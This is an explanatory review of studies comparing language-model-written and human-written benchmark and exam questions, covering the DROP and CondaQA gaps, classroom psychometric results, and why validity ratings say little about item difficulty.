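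The DROP gap is too large to explain by sampling error. GPT-4o scored 23.1 points lower on the human-written questions than on the model-written ones. With 66 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.4 points, or about a third of the gap. These particular human-written questions were harder for GPT-4o, but they may not represent human-written DROP questions in general.

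### An unusually hard sample of DROP

Gill and colleagues noticed that the scores on their human DROP sample were lower than those usually reported for the benchmark. To rule out a fault in their scoring, they gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions from the original test set. It scored 83.1, close to the 81.5 that OpenAI reports. The scoring was fine, but the sample was not typical:

| DROP questions given to GPT-4o | F1 |
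|---|---|
| Human-written, in the comparison | 61.7 |
| Human-written, 1,000 from the test set | 83.1 |
| Written by GPT-4 Turbo | 84.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's questions were therefore about as hard for GPT-4o as ordinary human questions. The 1.7-point difference is well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the gap comes from the low score on the human sample.

Gill and colleagues reject one possible explanation, the type of answer. Numerical answers get no partial credit, and 77% of the questions in the sample had them, compared with 61.6% in the full test set. But the share was even higher among the model-written questions, at 96.6%, and those were easy.

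Two other explanations remain. The passages may be difficult, in which case the comparison is fair, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its questions about the same passages and still produced easy ones. Or the passages may be ordinary and the human-written questions unusually difficult. The experts who wrote compositional edits had to choose questions to edit, and they may have favoured complicated ones. In that case the study compares a model's typical questions with a selection of difficult human ones. Testing GPT-4o on the other human-written questions about these passages should help separate the two explanations, since some DROP passages have as many as 70. If GPT-4o also scored in the sixties on those questions, the passages would be the cause.

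CondaQA does not have this problem. The scores of o3-mini and Llama on the small human sample were close to their scores on the whole development set.

### Different filters for people's items and the model's

Wrong or doubtful answer keys make items look harder than they are, so a larger share of them in one set would distort the comparison. The human-written and model-written items went through different filters, which affects the comparison in opposite directions for the two benchmarks.

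For CondaQA, Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer each question in the development and test sets. They kept a question only if at least four agreed, except for some with the answer "don't know", which they checked themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's questions needed only two matching answers out of three. This requirement is very weak for yes-or-no questions, because two of any three yes-or-no answers always match. Even if everyone guessed at random between "yes", "no" and "don't know", at least two of three would match 78% of the time, while at least four of five would match only 14% of the time.

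The model-written version of CondaQA therefore probably has more doubtful answer keys, although the team member's validity check will have removed some of them. Doubtful keys should make it look harder, but most models still did better on it, which strengthens the case that its questions are easy. Doubtful keys might also have contributed to the low scores of Llama and Gemini on the generated affirmative edits, though the other models were scored against the same keys.

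DROP's filter for human questions was looser than the one for GPT-4 Turbo's questions. Dua and colleagues collected at least two additional answers for each development and test question, but they removed only the 0.7% that workers marked as invalid, not those on which people gave different answers. GPT-4 Turbo's questions had to pass the two-out-of-three rule, which is strict when the answer is a number, because two people seldom make the same mistake in a calculation. The rule makes the model-written set easier by removing ambiguous questions and also some clear ones that people find hard to work out.

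Two questions about the same football game illustrate the problem. A crowdworker asked, "How many yards did Rivers complete?" The passage mentions quarterback Philip Rivers's three touchdown passes, of 35, 5 and 25 yards. A reader could add these and answer 65, but the passage omits his other passes, so his real total is unknown. GPT-4 Turbo asked for the total distance of Nate Kaeding's field goals in the game, which is 155 yards. Both questions call for addition, but the crowdworker's is harder, partly because it is unclear what to add.

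Flaws like this probably explain only some of the DROP gap. To account for all 23 points on their own, they would have to spoil nearly a quarter of the human questions. Dua and colleagues tested experts who reached an F1 of 96.4, and they could not have scored that high if flaws were that common throughout the benchmark. DROP's scoring also accepts the best match among several human answers, which reduces the effect of disagreement.

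Another kind of contamination is possible, because both original benchmarks have been public for years and the tested models may have seen some of the human-written items in training. That would make those items easier, which would work against the finding. Gill and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had reproduced old questions from memory. None of 50 generated CondaQA questions paraphrased an original about the same passage. Nine of 50 DROP questions did, which is not very surprising when a passage already has dozens of questions.

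### Why the generated items may be easier

Gill and colleagues think that GPT-4 Turbo's items are simpler than the human-written ones and follow the guidelines more closely. Crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines in slightly different ways and sometimes added touches of their own. These irregularities can make a human-written item look slightly wrong to a rater who sees the two side by side and has only the definition to go by, but they may also be what makes the item hard for a model. On this account, following the guidelines strictly improves an item's rating but also makes the item easier.

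Two questions about the star Sigma Octantis show how this can happen. According to the passage, the star lies more than one degree from the south celestial pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The crowdworker's question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree when there are no clouds. To answer, a reader has to consider both the star's faintness and its distance from the pole. GPT-4 Turbo's question is whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Hardly any star is reliable under cloudy skies, so a model can answer without reading the passage. The raters and the team member all judged this question valid, and it does concern an implication of the negation, as the guidelines require.

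The two questions written for another passage, however, require the same reasoning. The passage explains that adult manatees have no incisors, canines or premolars. The crowdworker asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, and GPT-4 Turbo asked the same about a canine tooth. The crowdworker's sentence is about twice as long.

Human-written CondaQA questions average 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones. About 68% of the human-written questions have more than 20 words, compared with 26% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues mention this difference as a possible sign of the missing complexity. Length alone is a poor guide, as the manatee questions show, and in the game theory comparison by Golub and colleagues, the model wrote the longer problems.

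How the team produced the items may matter as much as who wrote them. CondaQA's crowdworkers could earn bonuses for creativity, and DROP's had to write questions that the BiDAF model answered wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo faced no comparable test. The DROP prompts did include a check for complex reasoning, but the team chose among prompts by the share of valid items, not by how often a model answered wrongly. Gill and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step prompts and filters may have improved validity at the expense of difficulty. They left out a BiDAF-style requirement because selecting items that a particular model gets wrong can make a benchmark unnatural. The study therefore compares people who had a reason to write hard questions with a model whose prompts were chosen for validity, so it does not show how hard GPT-4 Turbo's questions could have been.

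### The advice to benchmark builders

Gill and colleagues advise against using language models to write a new benchmark for now, especially if validity is the only measure of its quality. They think generated items could be useful where complexity matters less, such as in large sets of simple checks for a basic skill. People should still write the items that test unusual cases and subtle reasoning.

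A builder could in principle keep revising the prompt until the items are hard enough. Each round would mean generating items, checking their validity, paying several people to answer them and then testing models on the result. Later generators automate parts of this loop, but people did much of the work in this study. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions almost for free, while the 1,242 crowdworker answers cost $1,744, or about $4.20 for every question that three people answered. Dua and colleagues spent about $60,000 on all of DROP, or roughly 62 cents per question, including the validation of the development and test sets. The comparison is rough because pay and procedures differed.

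The models in the study are also old. The generator dates from April 2024, and the tested models came out in 2024 and 2025. A current model might write harder questions from the same prompts. The strongest current models might answer nearly all the items correctly in both versions, which would hide any difference in difficulty between the versions.

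## Do exams taken by students show the same gap?

Teachers have also tested model-written questions on students, by putting model-written and staff-written items into an exam and comparing how well students do on each kind. In eight of nine such comparisons, students answered a larger share of the model-written items correctly. The median gap was about 7 percentage points, compared with 23 on DROP, and several of the studies were too small to distinguish a 7-point gap from zero. The model-written items usually separated strong students from weak ones about as well as the staff-written items, or slightly less well.

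All of these items are multiple-choice questions with one correct option and several wrong ones, called *distractors*. Many of the studies measure discrimination with an index, D, which is the share of correct answers among the top 27% of students minus the share among the bottom 27%. D and the correlation with the total score are on different scales, so it makes sense to compare discrimination figures only within a study.

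### Sixty dental questions that experts approved

Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write 30 items on endodontics, the treatment of the soft tissue inside teeth. Two experienced teachers wrote 30 more on the same ten topics, following the same format rules. Two outside specialists, who did not know the source of each item, checked all 60 for clinical accuracy, safety and fit with the curriculum, and approved every one. Nobody edited or replaced any of Claude's items. A hundred dental interns answered all 60 items in one supervised hour.

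The median facility was 0.84 for Claude's items and 0.715 for the teachers'. Thirteen of Claude's items had a facility above 0.85, compared with three of the teachers'. Mean D was 0.16 lower for Claude's items (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.27), and 11 of them had a D below 0.20, compared with two of the teachers'.

Some of the loss in discrimination follows from the items being easy. The top and bottom groups had 27 interns each. If 95 of the 100 interns answer an item correctly, D is only 5/27, or 0.19, even if the five who miss it are all in the bottom group. An item that easy will always count as a poor discriminator in this study, however well written it is.

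The distractors help explain why Claude's items were easy. Damor and colleagues call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of students choose it. All three distractors were non-functioning in five of Claude's items, and two of the three were in 14 more. None of the teachers' items had three non-functioning distractors. The prompt had required plausible distractors, and the specialists had raised no objection. Damor and colleagues think teachers know which mistakes their students tend to make, whereas Claude had no data about these students.

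Ten other reviewers guessed the source of the items and were right 29% of the time on average. The best reviewer reached 40%, while random guessing would give about 50%. The reviewers may well have seen a difference between the two kinds of item and misjudged which was which, although the paper treats the result as evidence that they could not tell them apart.

### Students rate questions under true and false labels

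In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) asked whether students judge a question more harshly if they believe a machine wrote it. A neurophysiology lecturer wrote 20 items, and GPT-4o wrote 20 on the same topics. A specialist checked GPT-4o's items only for accuracy and found nothing to correct. In a practice exam, 145 medical students answered all 40 items. One block of 20 was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by ChatGPT, but each block contained ten items from each source.

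The students answered 77% of GPT-4o's items correctly and 48% of the lecturer's. The mean correlation between scores on an item and scores on the rest of the test was nearly the same for both sets, at 0.29 and 0.30. So items can be much easier and still separate stronger students from weaker ones about as well, as long as they are not so easy that almost everyone gets them right.

After each item, students rated its relevance to their exam preparation and the quality of its wording from 1 to 7. Average ratings across the combinations of source and label ranged from 5.64 to 6.00 for relevance and from 5.44 to 5.82 for wording. The ratings therefore barely differed, although facility differed by 29 percentage points. Students rated GPT-4o's easier items as slightly more relevant, and Laupichler and colleagues suggest this is because easy questions threaten students' self-esteem less. The true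 source had no significant effect on the wording ratings.

The odds of a higher wording rating were 43% lower for items labelled as ChatGPT's. But each item seems to have carried the same label for every student, so the lower ratings may reflect worse wording rather than the label.

The difference in difficulty is also hard to generalise because a single lecturer wrote all the human items. Laupichler and colleagues note that the lecturer's items often combined several topics, while GPT-4o's tended to cover only one. In the team's earlier study of neurophysiology questions, which used ChatGPT 3.5, the pattern was reversed, with the two sets about equally difficult and the model's items discriminating less.

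### A course test with 4.5 stars

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) describes the final test in a university course on natural language processing, for which GPT-4o wrote all 22 items. Experts rated the items 4.5 out of 5 stars on average and left them unchanged. The 45 students who took the test rated them 3.8. The paper concludes that the items show strong discrimination and appropriate difficulty, and that such tests can match those written by people.

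Wróblewska and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model and report a mean discrimination (a) of 0.75 and a mean difficulty (b) of −4.31. For a student of average ability (θ = 0), an item with these values gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75 × (0 + 4.31))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.23)) ≈ 0.96

An average student would thus answer it correctly 96% of the time, and a student two standard deviations below average would do so 85% of the time. An item this easy may suit a test that only checks whether students have covered the basics, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much they know.

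Five of the 22 items dropped out of the analysis because every student gave the same answer, presumably the correct one. Of the other 17, ten have a negative discrimination (a). The true mean for the 17 is about −0.13, and the reported 0.75 is closer to the mean without the minus signs. When a is negative, a high difficulty value (b) no longer means that an item is hard. The paper describes an item with b = 9.26 as one that almost nobody answered correctly, but its a is −0.42, so the formula gives an average student a 98% chance of answering it correctly. The same calculation for all 17 items gives an average of 89% correct.

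Even the negative values are hard to interpret. The analysis put the exam answers and the students' star ratings on a single scale, so a student's θ reflects both how much the student knew and how generously they rated the items. The claim about matching human tests also lacks direct support, because the students did not take a human-written test for comparison.

Students tended to give more stars to the items that more of them got right (the correlation between an item's average rating and its share of correct answers was 0.48). Similarly, the Bonn students in the neurophysiology exam found the easier items more relevant.

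### Two medical exams in which the model's items did worse

*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) studied an exam that doctors in Hong Kong must pass to begin specialist training in emergency medicine. A team of 26 experts wrote 100 items for the real exam, and GPT-4o wrote 100 for a mock exam held three weeks earlier. Six reviewers, who knew whether the experts or GPT-4o had written each item, judged the first drafts. They found 14 of GPT-4o's items and one of the experts' unsuitable for the level of the exam. They found six factual errors in GPT-4o's set and four in the experts'. The experts and GPT-4o then revised their items until the reviewers approved both sets.

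The 24 doctors who took both exams still scored higher on GPT-4o's, with a mean facility of 0.78 compared with 0.69. They had three more weeks to study before taking the experts' exam, which should have raised their scores on it, so the true gap may be larger than nine points. Mean D was 0.22 for GPT-4o's items and 0.26 for the experts', a difference that was not significant. But with 24 doctors, the top and bottom groups contain only six or seven people each, so one person's answer changes an item's D by about 0.15.

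The doctors' scores on the two exams correlated at only 0.45. Two good tests of the same knowledge should rank people more similarly. But the group was so small that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72.

In paediatrics, the difference was mainly in discrimination. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) compared items written by Microsoft Copilot with items written by a paediatrician experienced in writing exams. Copilot wrote 120 items from a very short prompt. An examiner chose 25 that were accurate and covered a range of topics, and a consultant paediatrician confirmed the answers. The human set also had 25 items. Among 159 medical students, the mean discrimination index (D) was 0.19 for Copilot's items and 0.29 for the paediatrician's. Facility, the proportion of students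 who answered correctly, was 0.66 for Copilot's items and 0.59 for the paediatrician's (0.56 in one table), which was not a significant difference.

Three of Copilot's items had a negative D, so weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. Only 7% of students answered its hardest item correctly, although guessing among five options would give 20%. A wrong answer key or a very tempting distractor could explain this, but the paediatrician who checked the item had approved it. When Knight and colleagues instead measured discrimination by each item's correlation with the total score, the gap between the two sets was no longer significant (p = 0.09).

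### Four comparisons without a clear difference

Teachers did much more filtering in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley, 2025). GPT-4 wrote 220 items for a Scottish medical course, and the teachers rejected 31% of them, accepted 22% unchanged and accepted the rest with small changes. A few of the rejected items were correct and followed all the guidelines but were too simple. One described a woman with fatigue, pallor and a low haemoglobin level and asked for the diagnosis, which is anaemia.

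Fifty of GPT-4's surviving items and 50 written by staff went into practice exams for 142 students. Mean facility was 0.70 for GPT-4's items and 0.64 for the staff's, and mean D was 0.24 and 0.28, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Few of GPT-4's items were useless, and the two sets had almost the same number with a D above 0.2, the threshold that Ahmed and colleagues used for a practice exam. But only 12 of GPT-4's items exceeded 0.3, the usual standard for an exam that counts, compared with 24 of the staff's.

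*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared 24 items by GPT-4o with 24 by experts, all on medical imaging and radiation treatment. Staff screened GPT-4o's drafts, corrected errors and requested new drafts on two topics where the first were unusable. Among 82 students and 46 physicians, mean facility was 0.67 for GPT-4o's items and 0.65 for the experts'. Discrimination was 0.29 for GPT-4o's items and 0.27 for the experts'.

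Four experts also rated 24 of the items for suitability and teaching value. They agreed very little, with coefficients of 0.18 and 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so one expert's approval of an item was a poor guide to what another would think of it.

In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), by Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, a model's exam items performed about as well as the faculty's. The researchers had adapted an OpenAI model with local lecture slides, old exam questions and the faculty's publications. (The abstract names GPT-4 and the methods section GPT-3.5-Turbo.) In a real exam with 157 students, mean facility was 0.79 for the model's 15 items and 0.81 for the faculty's 14. Mean D was 0.08 for the model's items and 0.09 for the faculty's, so neither set separated students well. The researchers had excluded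 a fifteenth faculty item with a D of −0.22. Including it would lower the faculty's mean D to about 0.07, just below the model's.

The largest of these four studies took place in Portuguese primary schools. *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) compared published, human-written reading questions with new ones from GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and a two-step system in which a small model wrote the question and Gemma 2 wrote the options. Eighteen teachers and educational publishing staff reviewed 45 items from each source without knowing which source an item came from. They approved 33 of the 45 items from each of the human, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 sets, but only 25 from the two-step system.

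Only approved items went to the 284 pupils, and each item received about 45 answers. The human-written items had a mean facility of 0.77 and a mean discrimination (D) of 0.41. The two-step system's items were the easiest and least discriminating, with means of 0.80 and 0.34, and the other two sources fell in between. None of these differences was significant. Pupils chose every distractor at least once in 58% of the human-written items, 52% of Gemma 2's and 45% of GPT-4o's, so the human-written distractors may have been slightly more tempting.

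### The field study in 91 college classes

The strongest evidence in favour of model-written exams comes from *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prepared ten-item exams for 91 classes at American colleges, in subjects such as computer science, chemistry and mathematics. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took an exam written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In the other 20, all statistics classes, 478 students took items from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a standardised course for secondary school pupils.

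For each class, the researchers gave o3-mini the syllabus and past homework or exams. It wrote one item at a time, and a second call to o3-mini judged each item good or bad. The researchers added the first good and bad examples, up to five of each, to the prompt and repeated the process until they had 20 good items. One accepted item was about the main design problem in adding object-oriented features to a certain type of programming language. The judge rejected another because it was about the rules for submitting a laboratory report. In a final round, the judge removed any item whose answer key it disagreed with and ranked the rest by difficulty. The researchers used the ten it ranked hardest as the exam because they had noticed that o3-mini's items tended to be easy.

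Different classes took different exams, so the raw scores are not directly comparable. All students had also taken the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester. Isley and colleagues used it to place everyone on a common ability scale:

| Measure | o3-mini's items | AP Statistics items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
| Mean difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mean discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
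| Peak information of a ten-item exam | 3.85 | 2.61 |
| Ability at which information peaks | −0.51 | 0.32 |

O3-mini's items were easier than the AP items, with a difference in difficulty (b) of 0.79 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.94). They also discriminated slightly better on average, but the interval for that difference, −0.09 to 0.25, includes zero. For students up to about three quarters of a standard deviation above the average, o3-mini's exams gave more information about ability than the AP exams did. These are good results for items that no expert had edited, across subjects with few ready-made exams.

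The advantage in information comes largely from how the difficulties were spread. Ten items with a = 1.2 and identical difficulty would reach a peak information of 3.6. The AP exams reached only 2.61 because their items differed more in difficulty, so they did not all measure the same students well. A wide spread can help in a test meant for students of very different ability.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Isley and colleagues did not assign the two kinds of exam at random, and the subjects differed too. O3-mini wrote its items for each course, whereas the AP items came from a fixed pool of 24. Some of the AP items may have covered material that a class had never studied, which would lower the scores on them and might make them separate stronger from weaker students less well. A teacher's own exam would have been a stronger baseline.

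The discrimination estimates for single items are also less certain than they appear. On average, only about 17 students per class answered o3-mini's items, compared with about 200 for each AP item. With so few answers, the statistical method pulls an item's estimate towards the average of all items. It also assumes that every discrimination is positive, so even a wrongly keyed item could not get a negative estimate. Isley and colleagues report that none of o3-mini's items had low discrimination, but this may be partly an effect of the method, which makes it less convincing than the similar averages.

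### What the results have in common

| Study | Generator | Items (model + human) | Test-takers | Facility (model / human) | Discrimination (model / human) | Ratings or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 + 30 | 100 | 0.84 / 0.715 (medians) | 0.16 lower for the model | Experts approved all 60 |
| Laupichler and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 + 20 | 145 | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.30 | Students gave both 5.4 to 6.0 out of 7 |
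| Wróblewska and colleagues | GPT-4o | 22 + 0 | 45 | About 0.89 / none | Unclear | Experts 4.5 and students 3.8 out of 5 |
| Law and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 + 100 | 24 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.26 | Wrong level in first draft: 14 / 1 |
| Knight and colleagues | Copilot | 25 + 25 | 159 | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.29 | Paediatrician confirmed the model's keys |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 + 50 | 142 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.28 | Staff rejected 31% of the model's drafts |
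| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24 + 24 | 128 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.27 | Experts barely agreed |
| Hölzing and colleagues | Adapted GPT | 15 + 14 | 157 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.09 | Specialist reviewed all items |
| Leite and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemma 2, two-step system | 91 + 33 | 284 | 0.77 to 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.41 / 0.41 | Experts approved 73% / 73% (two-step: 56%) |
| Isley and colleagues | o3-mini | 10 per class + 24 | 1,686 | 0.60 / 0.39 | 1.3 / 1.2 (IRT) | Only o3-mini judged its items |

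The studies that found no significant difference do not rule one out. Linde and colleagues had 24 items from each source, and facility varied widely between items. Their 2-point difference has a 95% interval from about −10 to +14, which includes the 9-point gap in the Hong Kong exam. A study would need about 140 items from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap, and none of the exams in which the same people answered both kinds had that many. Recruiting more students would not solve this, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of items.

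Model-written items were easier in eight of the nine comparisons. If the two kinds of item were equally easy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Human-written items discriminated better in seven comparisons and model-written items in two, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, and several of those differences were tiny. The evidence that model-written items are easier for students is therefore stronger than the evidence that they discriminate less.

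Damor and colleagues cite several more such studies from 2025 and 2026, including a randomised trial. Isley and colleagues mention two smaller comparisons. ChatGPT's items discriminated slightly less in the one with 36 students and slightly more in the one with 207 people.

Editing may explain some of the variation. Among the exams in which the same people answered both kinds of item, the gap in facility was largest in dentistry and neurophysiology, where nobody selected or revised the model's items. It was 9 points or less wherever experts had chosen or corrected items, or researchers had adapted the generator to the course. This pattern is only suggestive, because the human item writers also varied, from one lecturer who preferred hard questions to a team of 26. Newer generators do not seem to have closed the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 is the most recent model in the table, and its items were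 clearly easier than the teachers', though that exam tested only one way of prompting it.

Earlier studies seldom collected both expert ratings and exam results. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from health education published up to November 2024. Experts rated GPT-4's items within 0.13 points of human-written ones on a ten-point scale for relevance, clarity and quality of distractors, but none of the studies had given students both GPT-4's items and human-written ones. For ChatGPT 3.5, facility was 5.9 points higher than for human-written items (interval −8.5 to 20.2). Riehm and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as very low.

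### Hard for students, easy for models

An item's difficulty for students may be very different from its difficulty for language models. Students often miss a question because they have forgotten a fact or never studied the topic. A model that has trained on the textbooks has much less trouble with recall. In the field study, o3-mini had to agree with the key of every item that entered an exam, and students answered only 60% of those items correctly. The model may have seen the proposed answers when it judged the items, so its agreement does not prove that it could have solved them all unaided. The Cambridge reading items that Chen and colleagues used are a clearer case, since they distinguished well between stronger and weaker students but were easy for GPT-5.5.

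Distractors also work differently on students and models. A teacher's distractor catches students when it matches a common misunderstanding. A model without that misunderstanding can rule out the option, which makes the item easier for it than for the students. The teachers' dental items distinguished stronger from weaker interns better than Claude's did, but both sets might be trivial for a current model.

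Some items are also easy for people but hard for models. On CondaQA, people answered all four versions of a question correctly far more often than o3-mini and Llama 3.3 did. Most of those questions need little specialist knowledge, only careful attention to what a sentence denies. A group of students would have found them fairly easy, so a benchmark builder who relied on the students' results might have thrown out items that were still hard for the models.

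## Why do quality ratings say little about difficulty or discrimination?

Correlating quality ratings with difficulty item by item is the most direct way to test whether the ratings predict difficulty. Such correlations are rare, and nobody seems to have published one between human quality ratings and the accuracy of language models. The closest evidence comes from the course test that experts rated 4.5 out of 5. Wróblewska and colleagues found that students gave more stars to the items that more of them answered correctly. They also found a correlation of −0.24 between an item's stars and its discrimination, so the items students liked better may have been slightly worse at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

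The students could also mark an item as reasonable, too easy, complicated or ambiguous. The share of students who marked an item as reasonable correlated with its star rating at 0.95. Items that many students found complicated or ambiguous received fewer stars and fewer correct answers. The students apparently liked an item less when they had trouble with it, whether because of bad wording or the subject.

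This evidence is weak. With only 17 usable items, a correlation of −0.24 has a 95% interval from about −0.65 to +0.27, and the discrimination estimates were already doubtful. Students may also like a question better when they feel sure of the answer. The rest of the evidence concerns how raters work, or compares whole groups of items.

### What the rubrics ask

*BenchBench* compared language models as writers of benchmarks. It summarised four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Six models then used the summaries to write new tests in nine variants, which differed in subject, language and the use of images. Two more models wrote items for one variant. The models wrote 16,669 items in total, each with a label from level 1 (very easy recall) to level 5 (very hard reasoning in several steps).

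Automatic checks then removed items that broke the required format or could not be scored reliably. A language model also checked for items that were ambiguous, badly posed or marked with the wrong answer. These checks left 14,893 items.

None of these checks concerned difficulty, but they removed a larger share of the items that were meant to be hard. They kept 96% of the level 1 items but only 80% of the level 5 items, and 92% of the standard items but only 81% of those the models wrote to trick other models. Part of the gap may come from format, since open-ended questions failed the checks more often than multiple-choice questions with one answer. The labels are also only estimates by the models that wrote the items. The pattern still makes sense, because a mistake in any step of a five-step question can make the answer key wrong, while a question about one fact needs only one true statement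 and clear wording.

Gill and colleagues suspect a similar trade-off in GPT-4 Turbo's reading questions.

Human rubrics also don't measure difficulty or discrimination. Two people rated a sample of the *BenchBench* items from 1 to 5 on ambiguity, correctness of the answer key, solvability and format. An easy question, such as the one about the library's closing time, would deserve full marks on all four.

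Educators have used one rubric of 19 rules for multiple-choice questions for two decades. Many of the rules concern clarity, and others forbid giveaways, such as a correct option noticeably longer than the rest. The rule most closely tied to difficulty requires wrong options to be plausible. Some other rubrics include a rule against trivial material. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, preferred the 19-rule rubric because it avoids such subjective rules. This makes the judgements more consistent but leaves out a rule that might have caught easy items.

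### Following the rules and students' results

Schmucker and Moore (2025), in *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, tested how strongly breaking the 19 rules is related to students' results. They used software to check 7,126 human-written multiple-choice questions from an American online learning platform against the rules. They then estimated the questions' difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 448,000 students.

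The number of broken rules correlated with difficulty at −0.04 and with discrimination at −0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that the count accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in difficulty and 3% of the variation in discrimination. The correlation with discrimination was strongest in physical science (−0.28) and close to zero in mathematics (−0.03).

This test avoids two problems that affect human ratings. The same software checked every question, so differences between raters could not affect the results. It also found an average of 1.5 flaws per question, so the questions did not all get perfect scores. Even so, how well a question followed the rules was almost unrelated to its difficulty. In an earlier validation, the software agreed with experts on 94% of decisions about single rules, but it got all 19 decisions right for only 38% of the questions. Such errors weaken correlations,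 so the true correlations are probably somewhat larger.

Counting flaws also obscures the differences between them. Questions with a conspicuously long correct option were easier, while negatively worded questions were harder. When Schmucker and Moore entered all 19 judgements separately into a statistical model, its predictions correlated with difficulty at up to 0.47. This corresponds to about 22% of the variation, but in mathematics it was at most 3%. A detailed checklist therefore predicts difficulty better than an overall verdict does, but most of the variation has other causes.

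Moore suggests in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* that flaw counts predict so little because some flaws give the answer away and others confuse the reader, so their effects cancel out. Moore sorted the 19 flaws by their expected effect and examined 1,230 items from a medical licensing exam, a primary school mathematics platform and a university course on databases. People took 14% to 29% longer on items with confusing flaws.

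The results for difficulty support this explanation less well. If opposite effects had cancelled out, separating the flaws should have revealed them. But in the medical and mathematics items, no group of flaws had a significant overall effect on difficulty. The number of flaws was clearly related to difficulty only in the database course (a correlation of 0.33), where difficulty was a label the teachers had assigned. Awkward writing may have made items look hard to the teachers, though harder topics may also be more awkward to write about.

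The amount of thinking a question requires is a more promising predictor of difficulty. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reports that the share of correct answers fell as the cognitive level of exam questions rose from I to IV. A rater who checks for clarity and a correct key has no reason to record this level.

### Checking an answer and finding it

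Most raters see the key, and it can hide a great deal of work, as in this question:

> Which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633? (Correct answer: 89 and 97.)

Suppose an item asks for the two prime factors of a number, and the smaller factor is 89. A rater can confirm the answer key with one multiplication, but a test-taker without a calculator may have to try the primes in order, and 89 is the 24th. A question about the prime factors of 15 would get the same ratings for clarity and correctness, although anyone who knows what a prime is can answer it at once.

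Having raters solve the items first may not be enough to make their ratings reflect difficulty. Students in the neurophysiology practice exam and the language processing course all answered the items they rated, but only the ratings from the language processing course clearly followed difficulty. This may be because the two groups were asked to judge different things. A question about wording leaves little room for raters to consider difficulty, while a general star rating can include it. A direct test would have raters judge the same items with and without the answer key.

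### Marks that bunch at the top

A rating can rank items only if it varies between them. In the *BenchBench* audit, at least one of the two raters found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 items (3.4%). Neither rater found one in the other 141, so this rating cannot show which of those items are hard.

This is a *ceiling effect*: most items receive the best mark or one close to it. Its size is easy to calculate for a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". The correlation between the verdict and facility is

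r = (difference in mean facility) × √(q(1 − q)) / s

where q is the share of items that raters reject and s is the standard deviation of facility across all items. Suppose that approved items have a mean facility 0.3 higher than rejected ones, and that s is 0.25. If raters reject half the items, r is 0.60. If they reject 3.4%, r is only 0.22, although the gap between approved and rejected items is just as large.

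The ceiling also limits how much a validity check can change a benchmark's difficulty. Ten models took the *BenchBench* tests (twelve in one variant). Their mean accuracy ranged from 81% to 86%, depending on which model had written the items, and averaged 83% across the six writers. If 3.4% of the items had fatal flaws and no model answered any of those correctly, removing them would raise the mean accuracy to about 86% (0.83 / 0.966).

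This is only a rough upper limit, because the audit sample was not a simple random sample of the items used to calculate the 83%. But it implies that flawed items could explain at most about 3 of the 17 percentage points that the models lost, so the remaining errors occurred on items that the auditors would have passed. A pass rate of 96.6% was also compatible with tests on which the models answered most items correctly.

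### When raters disagree

Raters can agree on most items and still rarely agree on which ones are flawed. The two *BenchBench* auditors gave the same verdict on fatal flaws for 97.3% of the items and disagreed on four. Of the five items that either auditor flagged, both flagged only one, so nearly all of their agreement came from items that neither had flagged.

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It was 0.32 for fatal flaws. On the 1-to-5 scales, it was 0.02 for the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity.

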